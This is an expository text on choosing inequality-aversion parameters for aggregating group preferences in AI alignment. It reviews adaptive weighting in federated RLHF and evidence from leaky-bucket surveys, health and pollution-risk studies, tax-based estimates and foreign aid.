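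Inequality aversion has a larger effect when something else makes utilities more unequal. Ding and colleagues doubled the priority of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas. At α = 0, this group received over a third of the labels, and its utility rose by 9 to 10 points while the others lost utility. Raising α to 6 under these priorities increased the utility of the worst-served tenth by 1.16 to 1.54 points, several times the effect under equal priorities. It also raised the average by 0.41 to 0.62 points, while the favored group lost part of its gain. At α = 6, a favored persona's double priority is fully offset once its utility, including the constant, is about 12 per cent higher than another's, because 1.12⁶ is about 2.

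A small change in weights can still matter when a developer must choose one policy and two are nearly tied, as P and Q are near α = 0.27 in the worked example. By contrast, Ding and colleagues' budget pays for thousands of separate labels, so a small change in weights affects only the purchases that were already close decisions.

### Letting training adjust the weights

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) make each group's weight depend on how well training has served that group so far. They revised the method in *APPA* (April 2026). Each group, such as a country, keeps its survey data private and sends only rewards to a central server. The model answers multiple-choice survey questions by giving each option a probability or by ranking the options. A group's reward measures how closely the answer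 matches the predicted responses of its members.

In the revised version, each round of training has five steps:

1. The model answers a batch of questions, and each group g returns a reward r_g between 0 and 1 for every answer.
2. The server computes a fairness index, which is the average over the questions of 1/(1 + CoV²). The coefficient of variation, CoV, is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. For a single question, this is Jain's index written in another form.
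3. If the index is at or above a threshold, the server trains the model on the plain average of the groups' rewards.
4. If the index is below the threshold, the server gives each group a coefficient c_g based on its remembered past reward h_g, and combines the rewards with the second formula below.
5. The server updates the model and then the memory, which becomes 0.8 times the old value plus 0.2 times the group's average reward in this round.

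The two formulas for step 4 are

c_g = exp((1 − h_g)/T) / Σ_j exp((1 − h_j)/T), with T = 0.1

combined reward = ln( (1/N) Σ_g exp(c_g·r_g) )

where N is the number of groups. Srewa and colleagues write the coefficient as α_g, but it is not an inequality-aversion parameter. The coefficients always sum to 1, and a group with a worse history gets a larger one. For two groups with remembered rewards of 0.80 and 0.70, the coefficients are 0.27 and 0.73.

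The memory starts at zero for every group, so this priority takes time to build up. If rewards stayed constant, the remembered gap between two groups would reach about half the true gap after three rounds and about 90 per cent after ten.

### Where the priority for lagging groups comes from

The weight of a group in the training update is the derivative of the combined reward with respect to r_g:

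w_g = c_g·exp(c_g·r_g) / Σ_j exp(c_j·r_j)

If the coefficients are fixed, a group gains weight relative to the others when its reward rises, because exp(c_g·r_g) rises too. For two groups with the same coefficient c, the weight of A relative to B is exp(c(r_A − r_B)), which is above 1 whenever A is better off. For example, if A's reward is 0.90, B's is 0.30 and both coefficients are 0.5, A gets 1.35 times the weight of B. The isoelastic formula instead gives the better-off group less weight for any α above zero.

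This happens because the coefficients are always positive, while Park and colleagues' formula is averse to inequality only when its parameter is negative. All the priority for lagging groups therefore comes from the coefficients, which can easily outweigh the exponential term. If the remembered rewards are also 0.90 and 0.30, B's coefficient is about 400 times A's. *APPA* includes the same derivative and acknowledges that groups with a worse history usually get more weight, but not in every batch.

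The ratio between two coefficients shows how averse to inequality the method is:

c_B / c_A = exp((h_A − h_B)/T)

This is the relative weight from the exponential family with k = 1/T = 10, applied to remembered rewards. With many groups, each coefficient is small and exp(c_g·r_g) is close to 1, so the coefficients determine nearly all of the weighting. For rewards around 0.85, k = 10 gives about the same relative weights as α = 8.5. Training changes the weights as groups catch up or fall behind, as it would under any fixed α above zero, but the strength of inequality aversion stays where the developer set it with T.

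A fixed negative value in Park and colleagues' formula already gives more weight to groups with lower rewards, although *APPA* describes giving more weight to under-served groups as "a behavior that cannot be achieved with a single fixed α". *APPA*'s memory differs by basing the weight on several rounds of training instead of the reward for one answer.

### Results against the average and the minimum

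The first version of the method, from December 2025, used a fairness threshold of 0.9. In one experiment, the reward was the cosine similarity between the model's probabilities and the group's. The model's fairness index was already above the threshold, at 0.97, before this stage of training began, so the server was probably using the plain average throughout. The scores are consistent with this. On Kendall's rank correlation, for example, the adaptive and plain-average runs both had a mean score of 0.28 and a score of 0.19 for the worst-served group. Srewa and colleagues still recommend this combination of reward and adaptive weighting as one of their two defaults for predicting probabilities.

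Their ranking experiments started below 0.9, so the adaptive formula could take effect. One used the Borda score, which gives credit for placing options in the right position, with more credit near the top. The adaptive rule averaged 0.61, compared with 0.58 for the average rule and 0.53 for the minimum rule. But for the worst-served group, the average rule did slightly better than the adaptive rule, with 0.47 against 0.45. In another experiment, the researchers trained on Kendall's correlation and also measured the Borda score. The maximum rule produced the highest score for the worst-served group, even though it rewards the model only for pleasing the best-served group. This reversal suggests that some of the differences reflect noise or the choice of reward.

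*APPA* raised the threshold to 0.99 and tested three small language models. Each cell in the table gives the average score across groups, then the worst-served group's score.

| Task and model | Average rule | Minimum rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, probabilities: Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Countries, probabilities: Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
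| Countries, probabilities: Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Countries, rankings: Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, rankings: Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, rankings: Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, rankings: Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
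| US groups, rankings: Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, rankings: Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The adaptive rule had the best scores on both measures in all six experiments with countries. Its largest gain over the average rule raised the worst-served country's score from 0.359 to 0.461, the 28 per cent improvement that *APPA* highlights. When the model predicted probabilities for US demographic groups, the adaptive rule again had the best scores for Gemma and Llama, but for Qwen the minimum rule had the higher average, 0.823 against 0.780.

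These results are hard to interpret as evidence about inequality aversion, because the average rule should be the best at raising the average. If the adaptive rule produces a higher average, training under the average rule probably stopped short of the best policy. The Qwen model trained on country probabilities is the clearest case, since its average fell from 0.730 before this stage to 0.726 afterward. The adaptive reward may have been easier to learn from. Differences in how far each model drifted from its starting point, or in how well it handled new questions, could also have contributed.

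The minimum rule is also at a disadvantage because the server takes the lowest reward separately for each answer, while the table reports each group's average over all questions. A group with the lowest reward on one question may still have a high average, so even perfect training under this rule might not produce the highest score in the table.

The reported fairness indices also warrant some caution. On the country probability task, the average rule's index is exactly 0.0300 below the minimum rule's for all three models. Separate training runs would rarely agree so closely, and *APPA* does not explain the pattern.

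*APPA* tests the adaptive rule only against the two ends of the inequality-averse range, k = 0 and k = ∞. It omits the most useful comparison, a run with k fixed at 10, which would show whether the memory and the threshold add anything to an intermediate level of inequality aversion.

### More numbers to choose

A developer who uses the adaptive rule sets a temperature, a memory and a fairness threshold instead of α. The memory determines how long a group's past treatment affects its weight. *APPA* keeps all three settings fixed in every experiment, with the temperature at 0.1, the memory at 0.8 and the threshold at 0.99, and leaves a fuller exploration to future work. Halving the temperature to 0.05 would double k to 20, so choosing it involves the same ethical judgment as choosing α.

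The threshold can turn the method on or off. On the country probability task, the models had a fairness index of about 0.94 before training with group rewards. At the original threshold of 0.9, the server would have started with the plain average, while at 0.99 it started with the adaptive weights. *APPA* gives a technical reason for the higher value, which is the need to keep those weights active for most of training.

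Yet the threshold also determines how much inequality the server ignores. Suppose nine groups have a reward of 0.88 on every question and a tenth has 0.60. The index is 0.9904, so the server uses the plain average even at the stricter threshold. If the remembered rewards had these same values and the server did not use the plain average, the tenth group's coefficient would be about 16 times that of each other group. At the original threshold of 0.9, the tenth group could have a reward of zero and the server would still use the plain average.

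## What do leaky-bucket questions reveal about inequality aversion?

Economists have tried to measure inequality aversion by asking people how much money they would accept losing in a transfer from a rich person to a poor one. In 1975, Arthur Okun compared such a transfer to carrying money in a leaky bucket. People who tolerate a larger leak put more weight on the poor, so researchers can convert the largest leak a person would accept into a value of the parameter. Typical answers give values well below 1, the Nash value, but a different question gave a value above 3 for the same people.

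### Okun's bucket and the rule behind it

Okun's example has one family with an income of $45,000 and four families with $5,000 each. A tax takes $4,000 from the rich family to share equally among the poor families. Each would get $1,000 if nothing were lost, or $900 with a 10 per cent leak. *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency* (Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan, 2017) explains that the leak represents administrative costs and the income lost because taxes and benefits weaken the incentive to work. Okun asked his readers how large the leak could become before they would reject the scheme. His own limit was 60 per cent, which would leave each poor family with a gain of $400.

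Anthony Atkinson used a similar thought experiment in the 1970 paper that made the isoelastic function a standard tool for measuring income inequality. According to *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality* (Creedy, 2021), the thought experiment was meant to guide the choice of exponent, which economists often write as ε. The person answering is supposed to be an independent judge of other people's incomes. Alignment papers use the same function with utilities in place of incomes.

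The rule for a small transfer follows from the weights. Someone with income x has a weight of x^(−ε). Taking a small amount T from the rich person therefore lowers welfare by T·x_R^(−ε). If a fraction f of the money arrives, it raises welfare by f·T·x_P^(−ε). The transfer is worthwhile if the gain is at least as large as the loss, which requires

f ≥ (x_P / x_R)^ε

The largest acceptable leak is 1 minus the right-hand side, shown as a percentage in the next table. The figures for ε = 0.2, 0.5 and 2 are from Gaspar and colleagues, and those for ε = 1 come from the same formula.

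| ε | Rich person has 2 times the income | 5 times | 10 times | 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 28 | 37 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 55 | 68 | 80 |
| 1 | 50 | 80 | 90 | 96 |
| 2 | 75 | 96 | 99 | 99.8 |

Values of ε that look moderate can imply accepting very large leaks. At a tenfold income gap, a judge with ε = 2 would take $100 from the rich person to give the poor person $1.

Researchers use the rule in reverse to find ε from an answer:

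ε = ln(1/f) / ln(x_R/x_P)

Okun accepted a transfer in which 40 per cent of the money arrived, and the rich family had nine times the income of a poor one. His ε was therefore about ln 2.5 / ln 9, or 0.42.

### The same question for two groups

A developer cannot transfer utility directly between groups, but a change of policy often lowers one group's utility and raises another's. The leak is then the part of the first group's loss that the second group does not gain. Under policy P from the worked example, where A has a utility of 0.90 and B has 0.30, a developer with α = 1 would accept A losing up to 3 points (hundredths of utility) for each point that B gains, a leak of 67 per cent. With α = 2, the limit is 9 points, a leak of 89 per cent.

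A researcher can calculate α from a single answer, but has to ask about at least two different gaps between the groups to check whether the isoelastic formula, which holds α constant, describes someone's judgments. Suppose a person would accept a loss of at most 2 points for a gain of 1 at policy P. This gives an α of ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.63. At policy Q, where the utilities are 0.75 and 0.42, the groups are closer together, so someone with the same α would accept a loss of only 1.44 points. If the person still says 2, the implied α is about 1.2.

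The small-transfer rule can also mislead when the change is large. In the move from P to Q, B gains 80 per cent of what A loses, and the rule gives a threshold of

α = ln(0.15/0.12) / ln(0.90/0.30) ≈ 0.20

while the exact switch point is 0.27. The error arises because the rule uses the initial ratio of 3 for the whole change, although the ratio has fallen to 1.79 by the end. The last small step towards Q would need an α of about 0.38 to be worthwhile on its own, and the exact value lies between the two.

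The error is much larger for the move from Q to R, where the rule gives a threshold of 1.82 instead of 3.48. A developer who had chosen α = 2 and relied on the rule would train R, even though Q is better under the full formula. The rule is much more accurate in Okun's example, where it gives 0.42 and Gaspar and colleagues calculate an exact value of 0.434. The two values are close because the tax takes less than a tenth of the rich family's income and adds only 8 per cent to each poor family's.

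### Students in Australia and Israel

Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, put leaky-bucket questions to several groups of students in two countries. In one question, person R is ten times as rich as person P. A tax takes $1,000 from R to give to P, but administrative costs use up some of the money. The students had to say how much must reach P for the transfer to be worthwhile.

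In a review of research on attitudes to inequality, Clark and D'Ambrosio (2022) report that the median ε was between 0.1 and 0.22. Under the small-transfer rule, this range corresponds to acceptable leaks of about 21 to 40 per cent at a tenfold income gap. A typical student would have wanted at least $600 to $790 of the $1,000 to arrive, and so would have tolerated less leakage than Okun.

Amiel and colleagues note that their estimates are much lower than the values economists usually assume when measuring inequality or designing taxes. The Luxembourg Income Study, for example, uses 0.5 and 1 in its main inequality figures. If a developer took the students' estimates at face value and applied them to the worked example, the whole range would lead to P, the same policy the utilitarian rule selects.

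The students' answers also cast doubt on the isoelastic function itself. Amiel and colleagues fitted it to the data along with two other welfare functions, one from the exponential family and one based on the Gini index, the most common measure of income inequality. The Gini-based function generally fitted best.

As Creedy describes it, the simplest Gini-based function weights people by rank, giving the highest income a weight of 1 and the lowest a weight equal to the number of people. With two groups, the worse-off group therefore counts twice as much, whether it is behind by 0.01 or 0.60. A person who accepts a loss of 2 points for a gain of 1 at both P and Q is following this rule. Doubling B's utility and adding A's gives scores of 1.50 for P, 1.59 for Q and 1.52 for R, so the rule selects Q. If people do judge by rank, an estimate of ε depends on the income gap the researcher chose for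 the question.

Seidl (2003), in *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*, objects that the experiment's design did not let the students perceive inequality as the Gini or Atkinson measures define it. Seidl also objects that the experiment was meant to measure aversion to inequality but forced people to behave as if they liked inequality.

A transfer can reduce inequality without increasing welfare. Suppose R has $100,000 and P has $10,000. If the tax takes $1,000 from R and all of it leaks away, both the Gini index and Atkinson's measure fall, because R is now less far ahead. Restoring the original level of inequality would require taking $100 from P. A student who cared only about reducing inequality would therefore accept a complete leak, so one who insists that $600 must arrive also cares about the total.

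The answers thus reflect a trade-off between equality and total income rather than a pure dislike of inequality. Since α expresses the same kind of trade-off, this barely weakens the low estimates as evidence for choosing α. The comparison between welfare functions is more vulnerable, because a question about two incomes provides little evidence of how people judge inequality in a whole population. Amiel and colleagues do not seem to have replied. The economics index IDEAS lists only one work that cites the comment, and Seidl co-wrote it.

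### When respondents know their own position

Real respondents are rarely impartial, since many would gain or lose from the transfer. In *Risk, Inequality Aversion and Biases Born of Social Position*, Beckman, Formby and colleagues (2004) tested how much this matters by comparing people's choices when they faced an individual risk, when they didn't know their place in the distribution (behind a veil of ignorance), and when they did.

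People took slightly more risk when they faced it individually than behind the veil. Beckman and colleagues conclude that economists make no serious error by treating inequality aversion as a form of risk aversion. But participants protected themselves against bad outcomes while also seeking unusually good ones. No single value of ε fits this pattern, because the isoelastic function penalizes spread at every income level whenever ε is above zero.

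Once people knew their positions, their choices depended very little on the size of the leak. They also showed considerable antipathy to gains for other people, whether richer or poorer than themselves. Richer American men were the least likely to support transfers that reduced inequality. The formula for ε assumes that a person accepts small leaks and refuses large ones. If someone refuses the transfer whether the leak is 10 or 60 per cent, the reason may be self-interest or dislike of the transfer itself, and a researcher who converts the refusal into a low ε will misread it.

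### Two questions for the same Finns

Veil-of-ignorance experiments had produced much higher values than the student survey, but they involved different people in different circumstances. *Leaky Bucket in the Real World* (Pirttilä and Uusitalo, 2007) avoided this problem by asking the same people two kinds of question. The study, published in a journal in 2010, used a postal survey of 3,000 randomly selected people in Finland aged 18 to 75. About 45 per cent replied, and the researchers reweighted the answers to match the population by sex, age, education and employment.

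The leaky-bucket question was whether to raise taxes on people with a disposable income above €3,300 a month to benefit those with less than €800. Respondents read that high earners might work less and that administration would use up some of the money. Depending on the version, €50, €25, €6 or €1.50 of every €100 paid by high earners would benefit low earners. With a fourfold gap between the average incomes of the top and bottom tenths, these amounts correspond to ε = 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Each respondent saw one version and could answer yes, no or "I do not know".

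The other question described two possible results of wage negotiations. In the more equal one, a low earner made €1,570 a month, an average earner €2,340 and a high earner €3,480. These figures matched actual Finnish wages, but respondents were not told so. The alternative had a higher average and wider gaps. In the version for ε = 1, its wages were €1,280, €2,580 and €5,190. Each respondent received the same value of ε in both questions. The table shows the percentages who gave each answer, excluding those who could not say.

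| ε in the question | Amount arriving from €100 | Supports transfer | Opposes transfer | Prefers more equal wages | Prefers less equal wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €50 | 29.6 | 36.3 | 71.7 | 8.2 |
| 1 | €25 | 28.6 | 36.5 | 66.0 | 8.9 |
| 2 | €6 | 23.1 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 12.5 |
| 3 | €1.50 | 23.5 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 18.7 |

No version of the transfer had majority support, so Pirttilä and Uusitalo put the median ε below 0.5. Leaving out the undecided doesn't change this, since only 45 per cent of the remaining respondents supported the transfer even when €50 arrived. In the wage question, a majority preferred the more equal distribution in every version, which puts the median ε above 3. The two answers were only weakly related. Of the 765 people who preferred more equal wages, 229 supported the transfer and 320 opposed it.

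The low estimate is less informative than it looks. Reducing the amount that arrived from €50 to €1.50 lowered support by only six percentage points, so many respondents seem to have judged the transfer itself and paid little attention to the leak. The survey also had no version with a leak below 50 per cent, so it cannot distinguish people who would accept a 30 per cent leak from people who would reject the transfer even if every euro arrived. The median also hides wide disagreement, since nearly a quarter of those who saw the most wasteful version supported it, which implies an ε of at least 3.

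There is a problem with the wage question too. Pirttilä and Uusitalo assume that wages follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of wages form a bell curve. If σ² is the variance of those logarithms, the isoelastic score M becomes

M = mean × exp(−ε·σ²/2)

They used this relationship to work out how much extra inequality would cancel a 10 per cent rise in the mean. But in the wages that respondents saw, the median rises by 10 per cent and the mean rises by more, about 22 per cent in the version for ε = 1. By the same formula, a person indifferent between the two distributions would have an ε of about 2 in that version and nearly 4 in the version for ε = 3. Correcting the ε values would widen the gap between the two questions.

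### Why the answers differ

Self-interest explains part of the opposition to the transfer. Averaged over all versions, 40 per cent of people in the lowest tenth of incomes supported it, compared with 10 per cent in the highest tenth. The people in between would neither gain nor lose, so they come closest to Atkinson's independent judge. But 40 per cent of them also opposed the transfer, while 25 per cent supported it. In the wage question, the effect on respondents' own wages made no significant difference to their answers.

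Pirttilä and Uusitalo think it plausible that people want fair pay for workers but object to unconditional transfers to those who do not work. The respondents' other opinions fit this explanation. People who blamed the poor for their poverty were less likely to support the transfer, and those who attributed income differences to hard work were less likely to favor equal wages. Both answers depended on why respondents thought incomes differed, as well as on how much they differed. The isoelastic formula uses only the amounts, so it cannot account for these reasons.

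The researchers also suggest that a constant ε may be too rigid. In one experiment they cite, people were averse to inequality at low incomes but indifferent to it at high ones. The leaky-bucket question compares the two ends of the distribution, while the wage question also includes the middle, so such people's answers to the two questions could imply different values of ε.

Another possible cause is how visible the loss is. Respondents can see how much money disappears in the leaky-bucket question, but in the wage question they have to work out for themselves what the more equal distribution costs. Amiel and colleagues warned that a method that emphasized the cost less might produce different answers. Guth and Munro (2020), in *Preferences for efficiency and redistribution*, repeat the warning and add that a person who refuses one proposed transfer does not necessarily oppose redistribution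 in general, because they might have accepted a different scheme.

To avoid both problems, they let 322 people recruited online divide 24 cents among five charities. Some participants saw how much of each charity's spending went to its programs, some saw each charity's share of earlier donations, some saw both and some saw neither. Information about spending lowered the average donation to the least efficient charity by 2.08 cents, or about 30 per cent. Information about shares lowered the donation to the leading charity by 1.04 cents, though this result was statistically weak. For participants who saw the spending information, adding the shares made no significant difference.

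Guth and Munro conclude that efficiency tends to outweigh equality even when the question does not emphasize a loss. This somewhat supports the low leaky-bucket estimates, but a charity with a large share of donations is a poor substitute for a rich person. Its beneficiaries may be worse off than those of a charity with a small share, so a participant who cared strongly about inequality would not necessarily take money from it. With about 80 people in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

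Both of the Finnish answers predicted opinions on taxes and benefits, so neither was mere noise. Pirttilä and Uusitalo tested five such opinions, each with and without controls for personal characteristics. The leaky-bucket answer was a significant predictor in seven of the ten tests, and the wage answer in nine. They conclude that society probably needs different values of inequality aversion in different situations. If a developer applied the Finnish results directly to the worked example, a value below 0.5 could select P or Q, while a value above 3 could select Q or R.

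## What values come from other surveys, experiments and public policy?

The Finnish respondents seemed barely averse to inequality in one question and strongly averse in the other. Estimates in the wider literature are similarly divided. Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek (2021), in *Inequality aversion for climate policy*, collected 435 estimates from 24 studies that infer the parameter from choices made in surveys or in actual policies. Most of the estimates lie between 1 and 2, and few exceed 3. They tend to fall below 1 when one identifiable person or country gives something up for another's gain.

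These estimates all concern the exponent in a planner's welfare function, usually with income in place of utility. A separate literature uses "inequality aversion" for a personal feeling. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) modelled a person whose own satisfaction falls when someone else has more or less than they do. If two people receive x₁ and x₂, the first person's satisfaction is

x₁ − a·max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − b·max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

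Here a measures the dislike of being behind and b the dislike of being ahead. Someone with a = 0.5 who is $10 behind feels as if they had $5 less. These parameters describe how people feel about their own position, whereas the planner's exponent describes how an outsider should weigh everyone's position. Del Campo and colleagues therefore set the personal estimates aside. A developer could easily confuse a with the planner's exponent, because Fehr and Schmidt's symbol for a is α.

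### Choosing between two societies

*Inequality Aversion in Income, Health, and Income-related Health* (Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei, 2019) asked 1,964 residents of Ontario, Canada, to choose between two policies for an imaginary country. Its people differed only in income and formed five groups of equal size. Respondents would never live there, so they had nothing to gain. They saw the results of each policy but no starting point, so nobody appeared to be paying for anyone else.

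Policy A produced Canada's actual household incomes. Policy B produced a 10 per cent higher average income and more inequality. Each of the five versions of B matched a different value of ε, and each respondent saw one version. The table shows policy A and the two extreme versions of B.

| Policy | Poorest fifth | Second fifth | Middle fifth | Fourth fifth | Richest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
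| A | $14,600 | $32,700 | $49,700 | $73,500 | $135,500 |
| B, for ε = 1 | $12,200 | $30,700 | $49,700 | $75,500 | $168,500 |
| B, for ε = 3 | $14,550 | $32,700 | $49,700 | $73,500 | $166,100 |

In the version for ε = 1, 72.6 per cent chose the more equal policy. The share fell to 52.8 per cent at ε = 2.5 and was still a majority at ε = 3. Hurley and colleagues put the median slightly above 3 and the mean at 3.27. At that mean, a society would give up about 56 per cent of its average income to have the rest shared equally.

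In the version for ε = 3, Policy B costs the poorest fifth $50 each and gives the richest fifth $30,600 each, while everyone else's income stays the same. Some people who rejected it may have objected to the rich pulling further ahead, whatever happened to the poor. The isoelastic formula cannot represent that objection, because a gain to one group never lowers the score if nobody else loses. Under the formula, rejecting Policy B can only mean putting an extremely high weight on the poorest group's $50. The written explanations allow for this reading. Among respondents who chose the more equal policy and gave a reason, 35 per cent mentioned inequality in general and 29 per cent mentioned the position of the worst-off.

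Rounding also inflates the estimate a little. Under the isoelastic formula, someone indifferent between the incomes in the version for ε = 2.5 would have an ε of about 2.2, and someone indifferent between those in the version for ε = 3 would have an ε of about 2.75.

Hurley and colleagues used the same method for health. Policy A gave the five groups healthy life expectancies of 63, 67, 70, 73 and 77 years, and policy B raised the average by 1 per cent while widening the gaps. The mean ε was 1.17 and the median was between 1 and 1.5, but hardly anyone seems to have an ε in that range. About 49 per cent of respondents appeared to have an ε below 1 and 48 per cent an ε above 3. In a statistical model with two types of respondent, the average ε was 0.3 for one type and 7.3 for the other.

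Because each person answered only one version, the two camps may have formed because many people decided for or against equality without paying much attention to the numbers, as in the Finnish leaky-bucket question. Between the versions for ε = 1 and ε = 3, the least healthy group's life expectancy under policy B rose from 55 to 61.2 years, yet the share choosing policy A fell by only about three percentage points.

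A third set of respondents saw health gaps that followed income, so that the poorest people also had the shortest lives. Under the isoelastic formula, their answers imply a median inequality-aversion parameter between 3.2 and 6.9, well above the value for health alone. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people may not regard gaps caused by smoking or diet as unfair, but do object when poorer people die earlier. Two earlier British surveys about health gaps between richer and poorer people produced even higher medians, 10.95 and 28.9.

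### Sharing the risk of disease

Cropper, Krupnick and Raich (2016), in *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes*, asked 913 people in the United States about pollution cleanups in a state with two identical regions. Most versions of the online survey described a risk of cancer, and one described a risk of lung disease. One program would leave a risk of 1 in 1,000 in one region and 9 in 1,000 in the other. The alternative gave both regions the same risk, starting at 5 in 1,000. If a respondent preferred the equal program, the survey raised its risk step by step until they switched.

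The median respondent switched between 7 and 8. The midpoint implies that this person would accept 50 per cent more cases of disease for the sake of equality.

Risk is something people want less of, so Cropper and colleagues changed the formula. With x_i for the risk in region i and λ for the parameter, it becomes

W = −Σ x_i^(1+λ) / (1+λ)

A region's weight is now x^λ and rises with its risk. The median answer gives λ = 2.8. The mean is only 0.72, because it excludes the 29 per cent of respondents who always chose the equal program.

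Neither number is on the same scale as ε, although Cropper and colleagues also call their parameter α. The regions' chances of avoiding disease are 99.9 and 99.1 per cent, and the median respondent would accept 99.25 per cent for both. Fitting the ordinary isoelastic formula to those figures gives an ε of about 440. The preference and the facts are the same, but the chances of avoiding disease differ by less than 1 per cent, while one region's risk of disease is nine times the other's. The choice of zero point therefore affects the estimate, just as the added constant affected the weights in the alignment papers.

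The mean leaves out respondents who preferred a risk of 9 in both regions to risks of 1 and 9, even though this helped nobody and harmed one region. Maximin welfare ranks those outcomes equally, so no value of α or λ represents a strict preference for the equal one. Confusion accounts for some of these answers, but 24 per cent of the people who passed all four comprehension questions answered the same way. Roughly half of this group explained their choices by citing equality, fairness or helping as many residents as possible.

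### Dislike of risk or dislike of inequality?

Some researchers ask people to choose a society without knowing their place in it. The difficulty is that a selfish person who dislikes risk can give exactly the same answers as an impartial person who dislikes inequality. Suppose a society has n equally likely positions and a person values an income x for themselves at x^(1−β)/(1−β), where β measures risk aversion. The expected value of joining the society is then

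(1/n) Σ x_i^(1−β) / (1−β)

This is the isoelastic welfare function with β in place of ε, divided by n, which doesn't affect the ranking.

Cropper and colleagues also asked about a coin flip that paid $10 or $90. The median respondent valued it at about $35 in cash, which gives β ≈ 0.74. A purely selfish person with this β, choosing behind a veil of ignorance, would be indifferent between a society where everyone has $35 and one where half have $10 and half have $90. A researcher who mistook that indifference for a moral judgement would report an inequality aversion of 0.74.

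Beckman and colleagues' comparison suggested that this confusion matters little in practice, and the cleanup survey provides more evidence. Respondents answered the questions once as outsiders and once as residents who did not know which region they lived in. Among those who did not always choose equality, the average equal risk they would accept was 6.1 in 1,000 as outsiders and 6.0 as residents, a difference that chance could explain. About a third of respondents changed their answer, with nearly equal numbers moving in each direction. Respondents' answers to the coin-flip questions were almost uncorrelated with their answers about disease.

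This makes risk aversion an unlikely source of the high values in that survey. It doesn't rule out risk aversion in every study, since attitudes to small sums of money may be a poor guide to attitudes to cancer. Del Campo and colleagues note that several studies measure risk aversion separately and correct for it. Others have people choose for an imaginary grandchild, which removes the respondent's own income from the question but not the uncertainty about where the grandchild will end up. According to Hurley and colleagues, earlier studies in which people chose between income distributions generally produced values from 2 to 3.

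### Reading a value from taxes

Surveys are unnecessary if existing policies reflect a society's views on inequality. Del Campo and colleagues call inferring those views from policy "revealed ethics". They admit that it rests on a heroic assumption, because existing policies may be bad, but still consider it useful for anyone who wants climate policy to be consistent with, for example, income tax.

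One common method assumes that governments design income tax so that everyone makes the same sacrifice. If someone with income x pays tax t, then u(x) − u(x − t) must be the same at every income, where u is the isoelastic function. Differentiating this condition gives

x^(−ε) = (x − t)^(−ε) · (1 − m)

where m is the marginal tax rate, the share taken from the next unit of income. Writing v for the average rate t/x and solving for ε gives

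ε = ln(1 − m) / ln(1 − v)

Paying 20 per cent of one's income in tax and 30 per cent on the next unit of income implies an ε of about 1.6. A flat tax implies an ε of exactly 1, because the average and marginal rates are equal.

Kot and Paradowski (2022), in *The Atlas of Inequality Aversion*, review estimates that assume taxes impose equal sacrifice. A comparison of 20 rich countries found values from 1 in Ireland to 1.79 in Austria, and studies of the United Kingdom found about 1.4 to 1.5. Kot and Paradowski also report serious doubts about the method, since actual taxes may violate equal sacrifice and some economists think nobody can test whether governments aim for it.

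Another problem is what ε means, because the equal-sacrifice method uses the formula differently from alignment papers, where the best policy is the one with the highest welfare. If taxation caused no losses, a government that maximized the isoelastic sum with any ε above zero would tax until everyone had the same income. Equal sacrifice leads to a much less drastic policy with the same ε.

The "inverse optimum" method comes closer to that use. Researchers assume that high taxes discourage work, so redistribution has an economic cost, and look for the ε at which the existing tax system would maximize welfare. Del Campo and colleagues found only two studies of this kind that met their criteria, both from the 1970s, with values of about 1 or more. The estimates depend on how much researchers assume people cut back on work when taxes rise.

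### An atlas of 55 countries

To cover countries without suitable tax data, Kot and Paradowski estimated inequality aversion from household incomes after taxes and benefits. They took the incomes from the Luxembourg Income Study, a database that makes national surveys comparable, and produced 388 estimates for 55 countries between 1967 and 2018. The estimates ranged from 0.97 for Peru in 2004 to 3.8 for Egypt in 1999, and 90% were below 2.5.

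They justify inferring a society's preferences from its incomes by arguing that parties offer different amounts of redistribution, voters choose among them, and the resulting distribution shows how much inequality the society tolerates. This is a strong claim even for democracies, where wages, inheritance and the government's ability to collect taxes also shape incomes. It is harder to accept for Egypt in 1999, when the presidential ballot had only one candidate.

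The calculation itself has little to do with voters. Kot and Paradowski fit a smooth curve to each country's incomes. Close to zero, the number of people at income x is proportional to x^(ap−1), where a and p are two of the curve's parameters. Average welfare under the isoelastic formula is finite only if

ε < ap + 1

They reject values above this limit because those values imply infinite welfare. They have no information about where the true value lies below the limit, so they treat every value from 0 to the limit as equally likely and report the midpoint, (ap + 1)/2.

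But the limit exists only because the fitted curve includes incomes arbitrarily close to zero. For an actual list of positive incomes, welfare is finite at every finite ε. A higher estimate means the curve thins out faster towards zero, so a country with few extremely poor households tends to score high, whatever the cause. The average estimates for North America and sub-Saharan Africa are statistically indistinguishable, despite large differences in their tax and benefit systems. The atlas describes income distributions and does not measure how strongly people in each country object to inequality.

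### Foreign aid

Some of the aid that rich countries send to poor ones is lost on the way, as in the leaky-bucket experiment. Del Campo and colleagues estimated ε from these losses and from consumption per person in the donor and recipient countries. For education aid to Zambia, reported losses were 89 to 94 per cent for seven donor governments, which gives values of ε between 0.52 and 0.74. These values are lower than most tax-based estimates, despite the large losses, because consumption was so much higher in the donor countries than in Zambia.

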